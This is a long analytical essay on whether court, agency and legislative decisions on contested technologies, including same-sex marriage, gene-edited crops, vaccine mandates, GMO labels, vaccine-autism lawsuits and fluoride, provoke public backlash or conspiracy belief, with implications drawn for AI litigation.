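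Keck accepts that these reversals happened but thinks they are only part of the record. No state had recognized same-sex marriages before the Hawaii case, so the first bans took nothing away in practice. The constitutional bans did more harm. Michigan's Supreme Court, for example, read its state's ban as barring public employers from giving benefits to employees' same-sex partners. But officials complied with nearly all the rulings that expanded couples' rights. In Massachusetts, more than 6,000 couples married within eight months, which created a group of voters with something to defend. In 2004, all seven legislators who faced primary challenges over their support for the ruling won. By 2007, opponents could not get the quarter of the legislature's votes they needed to keep a constitutional amendment alive.

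Rosenberg's account also leaves open whether the court or the policy provoked the reaction. When he presented it, the law professor Jane Schacter replied that abortion opponents would have organized anyway once they saw legal abortion spreading from state to state, only without the complaint about judges. Rosenberg answered that nobody can know what would have happened without *Roe*, but that uncertainty weakens his own thesis as well as her objection.

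Later events went against the pessimists. The Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationally in 2015, and Congress repealed the Defense of Marriage Act in 2022. Gallup found 60 percent support for same-sex marriage in May 2015 and 68 percent ten years later. Klarman can fairly answer that he always expected young people's views to win. The lawsuits may still have sped up or delayed that outcome.

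### Tests on public opinion

*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash narrowly: an event that challenges existing arrangements must turn people sharply against a group or policy, and the shift must last. The follow-up article, *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016), describes an experiment that tested for such a shift among 2,402 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of four news stories, chosen at random. The stories were about a state court legalizing same-sex marriage, a state legislature legalizing it, a gay pride parade and, as the comparison, gun control.

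The researchers then asked how warmly people felt toward gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. People who had read about the court or the legislature were no more hostile than people who had read about guns. The same was true of evangelical Christians and of people who strongly believe in social hierarchy, the groups most likely to react badly.

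An invented story about one state might be too weak to anger anyone, so the researchers also used a real event. On one day in June 2013, the Supreme Court restored same-sex marriage in California and struck down most of the Defense of Marriage Act. In the following days the researchers gave the gun control story to a new sample of people, whose answers matched those from before the rulings. Paid volunteers on a website are not typical Americans, but the researchers report that large national surveys did not change the conclusion.

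Barclay and Flores (2017), in *Policy Backlash*, compared courts with legislatures using real decisions. They used national polls and census data to estimate support for same-sex marriage in every state for each year from 1992 to 2015, then measured how support within each state changed when its institutions acted. In the year a state's highest court ruled for same-sex couples, support there was 1.89 percentage points lower than their model otherwise predicted. In the year a legislature passed such a law, it was 5.10 points higher. Each year that a state recognized same-sex marriage, however it was introduced, was associated with another 1.18 points of support, enough to offset the initial drop after a court ruling within two years.

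This is the best evidence that the venue matters to public opinion, but it is fragile. Given the margin of error, the 1.89 could be anywhere from roughly zero to almost 4 points. The 5.10 may partly reflect public opinion leading to laws rather than laws changing opinion, because legislators are most likely to pass a law when their voters are already coming around to it, while a court has to rule when a case arrives. The experiment randomly assigned which institution people read about, and the court did no worse than the legislature.

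Flores and Barclay's earlier paper, *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization* (2016), used a national survey that interviewed the same people in 2012 and 2013. According to the Williams Institute's *Extending marriage to same-sex couples has generated more support for LGBT rights* (2016), 47 percent of initial opponents changed their minds in states that legalized same-sex marriage between the interviews, compared with 24 percent elsewhere. This is evidence against backlash in general but has little to do with courts, because only California legalized through a court ruling in those months. The other states that legalized then did so through voters or legislators.

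One result does point to a reaction against a court. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* describes research by the psychologist Eric Hehman and his team, who used responses to a website that tests people's biases. They found that anti-gay bias fell faster in states after they legalized same-sex marriage themselves, but rose in states that never did so and had it imposed on them by the Supreme Court in 2015. People in those states may have objected more to a decision from outside the state than to one from a court, and an act of Congress would also have come from outside.

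### A dip, then a recovery

Most of these studies cover one issue over a short time. In *Backlash and Legitimation*, Ura (2014) examined the Supreme Court's effect on overall public opinion from 1956 to 2009 and tested two theories. According to the thermostatic theory, people want less of a policy once the government has supplied more of it. According to legitimation theory, the Court's authority gradually draws people toward its position.

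Ura measured opinion with an index of public mood, which combines dozens of series of poll questions into a yearly score for how liberal or conservative Americans want policy to be. For each year, he subtracted the number of conservative rulings that made the front page of the *New York Times* from the number of liberal ones, and calculated the same difference for important laws. He then estimated how mood changed with the running totals of these differences, controlling for inflation and unemployment.

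Both theories were partly right. One extra liberal ruling moved mood 0.09 points in the conservative direction in the same year, but its long-run effect was 0.09 points in the liberal direction. The gap between the current and long-run effects shrank by 28 percent each year. At that rate, the effect is about zero after two years and roughly 0.02 points in the liberal direction after three.

Laws passed by Congress had the opposite long-run effect. Each important liberal law eventually moved mood 0.26 points in the conservative direction, and Ura found no sign that this reaction reversed. If he is right, people get used to the Court's rulings but push back against legislation, which is nearly the reverse of what Rosenberg and Klarman's work suggests.

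A typical year's worth of rulings moved mood by only about half a point, far too little for a survey of 2,402 people to detect, so the findings of Ura and Bishin's team do not contradict each other. Ura estimated ten coefficients from 54 yearly observations, which makes the timing uncertain, but he notes that an older study of 18 pairs of polls implies a similar path. In that study, opinion on the issue started 7.4 points further from the Court and moved 2.2 points toward it each year, so it took a little over three years to recover. A poll taken shortly after a ruling would therefore find opinion when it is furthest from the Court.

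The recovery may not extend to most AI rulings, because rulings that did not make the front page had no measurable effect. Ura's data also end in 2009, before the parties split over the Court.

In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), Bishin, Hayes and colleagues tried to explain why journalists keep describing a backlash that surveys seldom find. They argue that leaders of opposing groups organize the resistance, which is then mistaken for a mass reaction. On this view, the reactions to watch after a decision are those of organizations that already cared about the issue. This explanation fits disputes over technology well, because most people have no opinion to change when a court or agency first decides such a question.

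### Gene-edited crops in the European Union

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants count as genetically modified organisms under a 2001 directive, so nobody may sell them without a safety assessment, official authorization and a label. The Court limited the directive's exemption for methods of causing mutations to those with a long safety record, such as treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, which breeders have done for decades. The rules therefore applied to a plant with one deliberate change but not to a seed with many random mutations from radiation.

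Within months of the ruling, researchers from dozens of institutes signed a statement asking EU governments to change the law, and seed companies wanted the same. A group of students started a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if it gathers a million signatures, but it fell far short. There is no good evidence that public opinion shifted. In a 2019 EU survey, only about a fifth of people had heard of gene editing in food, so few could have turned against the ruling.

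Governments mostly complied. Belgian officials, for instance, reclassified an ongoing field trial of edited maize as a trial of a genetically modified crop. France was slower. In 2020 its highest administrative court gave the government six months to bring national rules into line, and the government missed the deadline.

The reaction led legislators to reverse the ruling in part. The member states asked the Commission for a study in 2019, the study concluded in 2021 that the old law did not suit the new techniques, and the Commission proposed a regulation in 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in December 2025, more than seven years after the ruling. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the rules, though their seeds would carry a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides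 would not qualify for the exemption.

Most of this backlash was about the policy on edited crops and not about who decided it. For years before the case, plant scientists had been asking the Commission to exempt edited plants, and they would presumably have objected if the Commission had given the same answer as the court. Environmental and small farmers' groups, who had welcomed the ruling, opposed the legislators' deal just as firmly.

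Settling the question in court made the policy worse in one respect, because the judges could only decide whether edited plants fell inside or outside a definition from 2001. Legislators could create a middle category, and they did. A court deciding whether an AI system is a "product" has the same limitation, and the companies that lose will have a reasonable argument for going to the legislature.

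### The vaccine-or-test rule

In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to make their workers get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take a weekly test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the rule on November 5, using an emergency procedure that let it skip the usual public comment period. The rule covered about 84 million workers at companies with at least 100 employees.

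Twenty-four state attorneys general threatened to sue over OSHA's Covid-19 vaccine-or-test rule a week after President Biden announced it, before OSHA had published the text. More than half the states eventually challenged the rule, along with business and religious groups. An appeals court blocked it the day after OSHA published it, and another reinstated it in December. That month the Senate voted 52 to 48 to cancel the rule, but the House never took up the resolution. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three, and OSHA withdrew it later that month.

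Noncompliance cannot be measured here, because OSHA had said it would not penalize anyone before January 10 and would not enforce the testing requirement until February. There is also no good evidence that public opinion turned. Polls that autumn generally found the country close to evenly divided or narrowly in favor, with most Democrats in favor and most Republicans opposed. The parties had been similarly divided over vaccination before the announcement.

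The public and the politicians objected to mandatory vaccination itself. Montana banned employers from requiring vaccination in May 2021, four months before Biden's announcement, so its legislators were not reacting to a federal agency. In October the governor of Texas forbade even private companies to impose such requirements on their own initiative. Someone who objected only to OSHA making the decision would have had no reason to stop a company from making it.

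The judges mainly considered whether OSHA had the authority to impose the mandate. The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over dangers at work, not over a disease that people also catch at home and at ball games. Justice Neil Gorsuch began his separate opinion by saying that the central question was "Who decides?" On the same day, the Court let a different agency require vaccination for staff at hospitals that take federal money, because a statute gave that agency power over patients' safety. The opponents of the OSHA rule sued because they objected to vaccine mandates, but they won by arguing that the agency lacked authority. Opponents of an AI rule could also challenge an agency's authority, whatever their objection to the rule itself.

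### Labels on genetically modified food

In 2014 Vermont's legislature passed the first state law requiring labels on genetically modified food that would take effect whether or not other states passed similar laws. It took effect on July 1, 2016. Four weeks later President Obama signed a federal law that displaced it. The federal law also requires disclosure but lets companies use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone instead of printed words.

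Food companies were fighting labels on genetically modified food before Vermont required them. They and their allies spent about $46 million to defeat a California ballot measure in 2012, and similar measures later failed in Washington, Colorado and Oregon. Their trade association sued over Vermont's law, a federal judge declined to block it in 2015, and the companies then concentrated on lobbying Congress. Even so, several large manufacturers, including General Mills, announced that they would print the labels nationwide, because separate packages for a state of about 625,000 people would have cost too much.

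The labels seem to have made the public more favorable to genetically modified food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk surveyed people in Vermont and in the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared. They reported in 2018 that opposition to genetically modified food had fallen by 19 percent in Vermont relative to the rest of the country, and explained that a label gives shoppers a sense of control. This is the closest evidence on how people might react to a notice about hiring software, although applicants who learn that software scored them usually can't ask for a different recruiter the way shoppers can choose a different product.

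Opponents mobilized against Vermont's law and it was reversed, but public opinion did not turn against it and there was little refusal to comply. The industry mostly opposed the policy itself, as its spending against ballot measures in other states confirms. It also objected to state legislatures deciding the question, because 50 of them could write 50 different labels. This argument helped persuade members of Congress who had nothing against disclosure.

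The federal law then angered the people who had wanted labels. Opponents called it the "DARK Act", for "Deny Americans the Right to Know", and protesters dropped about $2,000 in bills onto the Senate floor during the debate. Most had been campaigning for years, so the law redirected an existing movement more than it created one. After the Department of Agriculture wrote the detailed rules, consumer groups sued, and in 2022 a federal judge found part of its plan for electronic disclosure unlawful. Congress has left the statute in place. The campaigners complained that many shoppers would never scan a code, and they would have made the same complaint if an agency or a court had approved the codes.

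## Conspiracy belief after court rulings on technology

The fights over vaccine mandates and food labels were mostly about what the government should require, but a court ruling can also change what people think is true. In 2012 an Italian judge wrongly held that a vaccine had caused a child's autism, which misinformed parents who read about the case. Critics of deciding technology questions in court sometimes go further and claim that people who lose such cases come to believe in conspiracies.

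A conspiracy belief is the belief, held against the available evidence, that powerful people secretly caused or hid something. Suppose a 55-year-old applicant thinks hiring software rejects everyone over 50, although independent tests show it doesn't. She has made a factual error. If she doubts the vendor's tests because the vendor paid for them, she distrusts the vendor. She holds a conspiracy belief if she thinks the vendor, the independent testers and the labor agency all know the software rejects older people and have agreed to hide it.

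These attitudes often go together, but different things change them. A clear test result may correct the error, and requiring testers to disclose who pays them may reduce the distrust. Neither is likely to weaken the conspiracy belief, because a person who thinks the testers are part of the plot will see another favorable test as more of the cover-up.

According to *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR*, about one in three Americans thinks that childhood vaccines can cause autism. In a 2013 survey by Eric Oliver and Thomas Wood, 20 percent agreed that doctors and the government still want to vaccinate children even though they know that vaccines cause autism. The surveys differ in date and wording, but the gap suggests that many people who wrongly think vaccines cause autism don't suspect a conspiracy.

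Some conspiracies are real. In 2006 a federal judge found that American tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories* explains that philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories are inherently defective or should each be judged on the evidence. Judging each on the evidence makes more sense for lawsuits, because discovery sometimes reveals a real cover-up.

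### Three kinds of ruling

Courts that hear cases about a feared technology can endorse the fear, reject it, or fault a government agency's reasoning without deciding the science. In the hiring case, a judge might find that the software rejected a woman because of her age, or that the evidence does not support her claim. If she instead sued the labor agency for approving the software, the judge might order the agency to explain its approval better without deciding whether the software is fair.

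Someone who already believes in a cover-up can treat any of these rulings as evidence of it. To that person, an endorsement seems to prove the harm, a rejection seems to show that the judge is involved, and an order to the agency suggests that officials had something to hide.

### The Rimini ruling

Italy has had a compensation scheme for people injured by vaccines since 1992. In 2008 a family filed a claim for their son, who had received the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine in 2004 and was diagnosed with a developmental disorder a year later. Rizzi, Attwell and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the case in *Legitimising a 'zombie idea'* from court files and interviews with state lawyers and health officials. The military doctors who assess such claims rejected this one on the technical ground that the MMR vaccine was not compulsory, and an appeal to the health ministry also failed. When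 the family sued in Rimini in June 2010, no official had examined whether the vaccine had caused the boy's autism.

The state's lawyer did not examine it either. The state argued only that the family should have sued the local health authority instead of the Ministry of Health, an argument Italy's highest civil court had rejected the year before. No state lawyer attended the hearing in November 2010, so the family's medical reports were the only evidence. The lawyer who later handled the appeal blamed an oversight and an enormous caseload. Officials had also thought the family was unlikely to win and that an appeal would correct any mistake.

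Italian judges have wide freedom in choosing experts, and the one appointed in this case was a forensic pathologist with no specialist knowledge of vaccines. A regional health official told the researchers that the expert was "certainly not in favour of vaccinations". The expert's report of March 2012 relied heavily on a 1998 paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield, which had suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The *Lancet*, which published the paper, had retracted it in 2010. The judge accepted the report and awarded the family compensation.

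The ministry appealed, this time with scientific evidence. On February 13, 2015, an appeal court in Bologna reversed the ruling, according to UC Law SF. The appeal court's expert found no scientific evidence that vaccines cause autism and criticized the first expert for relying on Wakefield. The expert also explained that the timing of the boy's diagnosis, after his vaccination, did not show that the vaccine had caused his autism.

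By then a court in Milan had made a similar mistake. In 2014 it blamed a child's autism on a six-in-one vaccine that no scientific paper had ever linked to the condition. An appeal court reversed that ruling too, and none of the newspapers that Rizzi and colleagues checked reported the reversal.

The appeal lawyer in the Rimini case told the researchers that "everyone knows the Rimini decision, but very few know the Bologna appeal". The press isn't solely to blame for this, since three of the five national newspapers in the researchers' sample covered the Rimini ruling and all five covered its reversal. But the first ruling came almost three years earlier, and it kept circulating on social media after the appeal court overturned it.

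### What happened to vaccination in Italy

Carrieri, Madio and Principe (2019), in *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news*, tried to measure the ruling's effect on vaccination. They report that Google searches in Italy for "vaccines autism" rose by 600 percent after March 2012. Researchers could not identify the ruling's effect from national vaccination rates alone, because the whole country heard about it at about the same time and other things were changing too.

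The economists therefore compared regions by how many homes could get broadband, reasoning that alarming stories about the ruling would reach more parents where coverage was better. Coverage depended largely on old telephone lines and terrain, which have no obvious connection to parents' opinions of vaccines.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one place with the change in another. Suppose vaccination falls from 94 to 90 percent in a well-connected region and from 94 to 93 percent in a poorly connected one. The first region lost 4 points and the second lost 1, so they would attribute the extra 3-point drop to better internet after the ruling.

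The data covered 21 regions from 2006 to 2016. In simplified form, the equation was:

*Y = β₁ × Post + β₂ × B + β₃ × (Post × B) + controls*

*Y* is the percentage of two-year-olds in a region who have had a given vaccine. *Post* is 1 in the years after the ruling and 0 before it, and *B* is the percentage of households that could get broadband. The key coefficient, *β₃*, measures how much more vaccination fell after the ruling for each extra percentage point of broadband coverage. The controls include each region's income and share of university graduates, its permanent differences from other regions, and a steady trend over time.

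| Vaccine | Fall in vaccination for each 10 points more broadband | Same estimate, allowing each region its own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 1.44 points | 1.93 points |
| Hepatitis B | 1.55 points | 1.31 points |
| Polio | 1.23 points | 1.01 points |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 1.14 points | 1.01 points |
| Hib, a cause of meningitis | 0.73 points (could be chance) | 0.38 points (could be chance) |

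The economists then reran the calculation 2,000 times with randomly chosen dates and broadband figures. The results averaged about zero, and the real estimates were far larger than nearly all of them. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because the margin of error puts the MMR estimate anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5 points.

The estimates leave out part of the ruling's effect. Parents who heard about Rimini on television would have been just as worried in regions with poor internet as in regions with good internet, and the method cannot detect a change that was the same everywhere. The estimates may also include the effects of other vaccine scares that spread online in the years after March 2012. Those years also brought the Milan ruling and reports that wrongly linked a flu vaccine to the deaths of elderly people.

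Carrieri and colleagues also suggest, wrongly, that Hib vaccination did not measurably fall because Hib was only recommended, while the other vaccines, including MMR, were compulsory and attracted more misinformation. But MMR was not compulsory until 2017, and MMR vaccination had one of the largest falls. Chance is a better explanation, especially since Italian clinics commonly gave the Hib vaccine in the same injection as the polio and hepatitis B vaccines.

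MMR vaccination in Italy fell from 90 percent in 2013 to 85 percent in 2015, and the country had about 5,000 measles cases in 2017. Parliament made ten vaccines compulsory that year. Rizzi and colleagues think the two rulings contributed to the fall, but do not claim they fully explain it. They also mention parents' poor awareness of what vaccines do, false stories already in circulation, and the government's failure to respond.

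Carrieri and colleagues measured vaccination, not conspiracy belief. A mother who postponed her son's MMR injection because a judge had linked it to autism might trust judges completely and suspect nobody of hiding anything, having only learned a factual error from a court.

The closest thing to evidence of conspiracy belief in Italy is the impression of one lawyer, who handled the Rimini appeal and told Rizzi's team that people came to think the drug companies were playing a "perverse game" and the ministry was making money from it.

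### The Omnibus Autism Proceeding

American families made similar claims in a special federal court, usually called the vaccine court, which has heard cases since 1988. Its judges, known as special masters, award compensation from a fund supported by a 75-cent tax on each dose of vaccine. In the 2000s, about 5,000 autism claims were pending, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The special masters handled them together in the Omnibus Autism Proceeding, trying a few test cases first.

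In three of the test cases, families blamed the MMR vaccine combined with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some other vaccines. The special masters rejected all three claims on February 12, 2009. Special master George Hastings called the evidence "overwhelmingly contrary" to one family's arguments, according to CIDRAP's *US court rejects vaccines-autism link*. A lawyer for another family said that people had considered these cases among the strongest, the Los Angeles Times' *No evidence of autism-vaccine link, court rules* reported. Special masters rejected three more cases, about thimerosal alone, in March 2010. Two of the 2009 cases reached a federal appeals court, which upheld both rulings in 2010, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Autism Decisions and Background Information*.

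The vaccine court did much of what procedural justice theory recommends. Kirkland (2016), in *Our Immunization Social Order*, describes a court that accepts all kinds of evidence, pays the families' lawyers whether they win or lose, and gives families as long as they want to prepare their case. Families only have to show that a vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, a lower standard than most scientists would use. Hastings praised the losing family's "loving, caring and courageous nature", according to American Medical News (2009).

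None of this satisfied the most committed critics. Kirkland writes that "no vaccine critic has backed down and said they were wrong". Many activist parents think the court's requirements are part of a government plan to hide vaccine injuries by denying claims. One activist described the court as a place where government lawyers defend a government program "before government judges". Kirkland also thinks rejected claims gave the movement something to organize against.

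But the claims of a cover-up began before the rulings. *A Broken Trust*, an article about the controversy, recounts that in 2005 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused officials of hiding evidence about mercury in vaccines to protect drug companies from lawsuits. Most of the activists who called the court corrupt after 2009 belonged to a movement that already distrusted the government.

The proceeding did supply new material for the story. Andrew Zimmerman, a neurologist, had written an opinion for the government against a link between vaccines and autism. Respectful Insolence (2019), a blog that criticizes the anti-vaccine movement, quotes a later statement in which Zimmerman says that the answer may be different for a subset of children. He learned during another case that his original opinion had gone before the court without this qualification. He also complained that some media reports had misrepresented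 his views.

Activists presented the episode as proof that government lawyers had deceived the court. Zimmerman's account, if it is right, is a fair criticism of how those lawyers handled his evidence, but it doesn't undermine the rulings much because the special masters relied on many other experts and on large studies of children.

The rulings' effect on wider public opinion is unknown. In a University of Michigan survey from January 2009, a few weeks before the first rulings, a quarter of parents agreed that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children. No one appears to have published results from asking a comparable group the same question soon afterward.

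The movement that lost in court later gained power over the agencies. Kennedy became health secretary in 2025, and that November the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to cast doubt on the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a program on vaccine injuries. In *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, Alvarado (2026) lists a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system, and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. In *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*, Aboulenein calls it the latest step by a "longtime anti-vaccine activist" to reshape federal vaccine policy. The rulings remain legally final, but the government that defended them no longer firmly supports their conclusion.

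### Wireless radiation and fluoride

Kennedy's former organization, Children's Health Defense, and other groups sued the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) over radiation from phones and other wireless devices. The FCC had set its exposure limits in 1996 and decided in 2019 to keep them. In August 2021 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the commission had not properly explained why the limits protect people from harms other than cancer.

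The judges thought the FCC had relied on brief assurances from the Food and Drug Administration and had not dealt adequately with evidence about children, long-term exposure or the environment. They accepted the FCC's explanation about cancer, left the limits in force and ordered the agency to explain itself better. The majority wrote that it took "no position in the scientific debate".

An agency can lose a case like this even if its limits are safe, because the judges review its explanation for them. Kennedy nevertheless said that the decision exposed the FCC and the Food and Drug Administration as captive agencies that served the telecommunications industry. The court had faulted the FCC's explanation but had not found corruption. Four years later the FCC still had not given a better explanation, which made it easier for campaigners to argue that it had none.

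The 2024 ruling on fluoride went further into the science. Many American water systems add fluoride to prevent tooth decay, and the recommended level is 0.7 milligrams per liter. In 2016, opponents asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban the practice under a law on toxic chemicals, and sued when it refused. The law required the judge to weigh the evidence afresh instead of only reviewing the agency's reasons. In September 2024, after two trials, Judge Edward Chen found that fluoridation at the recommended level poses an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ.

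Chen found a risk, but he said his finding did not "conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health". The EPA's usual method requires people's exposure to be no more than a tenth of the dose considered hazardous. Chen used 4 milligrams per liter as the hazardous level, which gives a limit of 0.4, below the recommended level. He ordered the EPA to respond but left the form of the response to the agency, noting that the law allows anything from a warning label to a ban.

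A month earlier, a federal research program had concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride above 1.5 milligrams per liter is associated with lower IQ in children. It did not have enough data to say whether 0.7 milligrams, the level Americans drink, has any effect. A careful reader of both documents would know that the question was still open at that level.

Some towns, including Yorktown, New York, stopped adding fluoride soon after Chen's ruling. In November 2024 Kennedy called fluoride "an industrial waste" and wrote that the incoming administration would advise every water system to remove it. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025. The EPA appealed the ruling, and the Trump administration continued the appeal. The bans are weak evidence of conspiracy belief, because supporters also argued that people should be able to choose what is in their water.

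Conspiracy theories about both technologies are older than the rulings. In the 1950s some Americans thought that fluoridation was a communist plot. In Oliver and Wood's 2013 survey, 12 percent agreed that fluoridation is a secret way for chemical companies to dump dangerous waste, and 20 percent agreed that health officials know cell phones cause cancer but do nothing because large corporations won't let them. No published survey appears to have measured such beliefs just before and just after either ruling.

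### Does losing in court breed conspiracy belief?

The claim that court rulings on technology lead to conspiracy belief and change people's behavior depends on four things. People have to hear about the ruling, and they have to treat it as evidence about the technology. The losers have to blame their defeat on corruption. Then people have to behave differently, for example by refusing a vaccine.

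Google searches show that the public heard about the Rimini ruling. Most rulings get less notice, and few American cell phone users could describe the FCC case. People who do hear of a ruling may hear a garbled version. In 2009, for example, American Medical News, a newspaper for doctors, reported that the special masters had cleared an MMR vaccine "containing thimerosal", although the MMR vaccine has never contained it.

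There is indirect evidence that people treat rulings as information about a technology. Besides the fall in vaccination, Rizzi and colleagues report that autism's share of Italian compensation claims rose from about 26 percent in 2010 to 46 percent in 2015. Some families may have been persuaded that vaccines cause autism, while others may only have learned that a court might award them compensation.

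An experiment on statements by officials found a much weaker effect. In *Legislator criticism of a candidate's conspiracy beliefs reduces support for the conspiracy* (2022), Wu, Carey, Nyhan and colleagues had 5,575 Americans read an article about Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress. She had supported QAnon, the theory that Donald Trump is secretly fighting a ring of Satan-worshipping pedophiles. Some versions quoted another member of Congress criticizing her support for QAnon.

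Criticism from a named Republican or Democrat lowered people's ratings of QAnon by about 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It had no measurable effect among Republicans, who had initially rated QAnon higher, at 24 points compared with 7 among Democrats. A judge might be more persuasive than a member of Congress, but the researchers did not test that.

The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent did the best-known work on how losers explain defeat. In *Conspiracy Theories are for Losers* (2011), Uscinski, Parent and Torres searched letters to the editor of the *New York Times* from 1897 to 2010 for accusations of conspiracy, and checked the results against letters to the *Chicago Tribune*. Under Republican presidents, accusations against the right and big business outnumbered those against the left and communists by about three to one. Under Democratic presidents, the two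 kinds were about equally common. A later Eurozine essay, *The election was rigged, the news is fake*, states the conclusion bluntly: "The losing side will inevitably accuse the winners of conspiring."

"Inevitably" is too strong. Editors choose which letters to print, so the letters may reflect what interested editors as well as what readers believed. They probably don't reveal much about the attitudes of political elites, according to Good Authority. The research is also about losing power in elections, which affects half the country for years, while most lawsuits directly affect only a few people.

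The lawsuits over the 2020 presidential election come closer to a test, although they were not about a feared technology, apart from some claims about voting machines. Trump and his allies lost nearly all of them. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand surveyed voters three days after news organizations declared Joe Biden the winner, before most of the rulings. Most of the Trump voters in their sample already thought Trump had won. Their answers suggested that most would accept Biden's victory if Trump conceded or lost his legal challenges, although 40 percent said they would consider Biden illegitimate either way.

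Most Trump voters did not change their minds, as those answers implied they would. Kevin Arceneaux and Rory Truex kept surveying Americans over the following weeks and found that the share of Republicans who thought the election fraudulent hardly changed, even after important events. The court defeats did little to reduce a belief that was already widespread. Because Trump kept repeating the claim, nobody can tell what effect the rulings would have had if he had conceded.

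How the cases ended may also have mattered. A 2022 review by eight prominent conservatives counted 64 cases. Judges dismissed 20 of them before hearing the merits, the plaintiffs withdrew 14, and Trump's side won one of the remaining 30. Anyone who heard only about the early dismissals could believe that no court had looked at the evidence. An AI case that is dismissed for lack of standing or settled could create the same impression.

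Evidence on behavior comes from other sources. In a 2014 experiment, Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas found that people who had read material supporting anti-vaccine conspiracy theories were less willing to vaccinate an imaginary child. Parents in Italy did vaccinate their children less, but nobody measured whether they believed in a conspiracy. Some American towns changed their water after the fluoride ruling, but local officials made that decision, whatever residents believed.

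No study has followed the same people through all four steps, and the evidence for different steps comes from cases with opposite outcomes. People in Rimini heard about the ruling and changed their behavior after the family that blamed the vaccine won, while activists blamed corruption after families lost in the vaccine court. The best-supported danger is therefore that a court spreads a false claim by endorsing it. A defeat gives committed believers another grievance, but nobody has shown that it turns many other people into believers.

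### Which corrections work

A court opinion that rejects a false claim is a correction, and psychologists have tested many kinds of correction. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, by Lukasz Stasielowicz, combines 56 samples with nearly 28,000 participants. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, so the average person who received a correction held conspiracy beliefs less strongly than about 56 percent of people who had not.

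*Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports that checking the specific claims in a theory, such as its dates and numbers, worked better than ridicule or general lessons in skepticism. Corrections also worked better when they offered another explanation of the events. Some attempts had no effect or seemed to strengthen the belief. Most of the studies measured belief only immediately afterward, and many had a high risk of bias, so even the small average effect may be an overestimate.

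*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), an earlier review of 25 studies, reached a partly different conclusion. It found that most interventions failed and that training in critical thinking did best. One of the most effective was a three-month university course on pseudoscience. The two findings may be compatible, since months of teaching is very different from a short warning to be skeptical. Biddlestone and colleagues (2025) tested advance warnings and found that they did not reduce specific conspiracy beliefs, though they strengthened some opposing beliefs.

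In a good judicial opinion, judges answer the losing side's evidence point by point, the approach Stasielowicz found more effective. But they often can't offer another explanation. The special masters could tell the families that vaccines had not caused their children's autism, but not what had, because scientists do not fully understand its causes.

The people at the center of a lawsuit are probably the hardest to persuade. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 experimental samples, found that false beliefs were more likely to persist after correction when people had come up with reasons to support them. Parents who spend years building a case with lawyers and experts develop such reasons more thoroughly than participants in an experiment do.

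A correction also has to reach the people who heard the original claim. In Italy, officials told Rizzi and colleagues that they now pay attention to sensitive health cases from the start, and some regions give courts lists of doctors who know about vaccines. In a later case in 2017, the judge who had ruled for the Rimini family rejected a link between vaccines and autism. But the state lawyers still had no press office to publicize the cases they won.

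### Evidence about AI

No published study appears to have measured conspiracy belief before and after a court ruling on AI. Most major AI rulings so far have been about copyright, where the dispute is over what the law allows, not whether a hidden danger exists.

Suspicion has nevertheless grown around one of those cases. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly criticized the company's use of copyrighted material in October 2024. The next month, lawyers for The New York Times named him in a court filing as someone who might have relevant documents, and he died about a week later. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute, and claims that he was murdered spread widely online. The judge had not yet ruled on fair use, so these claims cannot be a reaction to losing in court.

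Rulings about AI can also become outdated in a way that the vaccine rulings did not. The MMR vaccine changes little from year to year, so a correct ruling about it stays correct. But if a court rightly found that a hiring program rejected older applicants, the vendor might fix the program the next month. People who cited the ruling against the new version would then be wrong, and no appeal would correct their error because the ruling was right when it was made.

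Researchers know more about using AI to correct conspiracy beliefs. In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a chatbot, which responded to their reasons one by one. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The theories were mostly about familiar subjects, such as the assassination of John F. Kennedy and COVID-19. People who think AI companies are hiding something may be less willing to believe a chatbot made by one of them.

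## Chatbots and harm to children in all three venues

Courts, a federal agency and several legislatures have all considered who is responsible when a chatbot harms a child. They began at about the same time, so the three venues are easier to compare on this issue than on copyright, which has stayed mostly in court.

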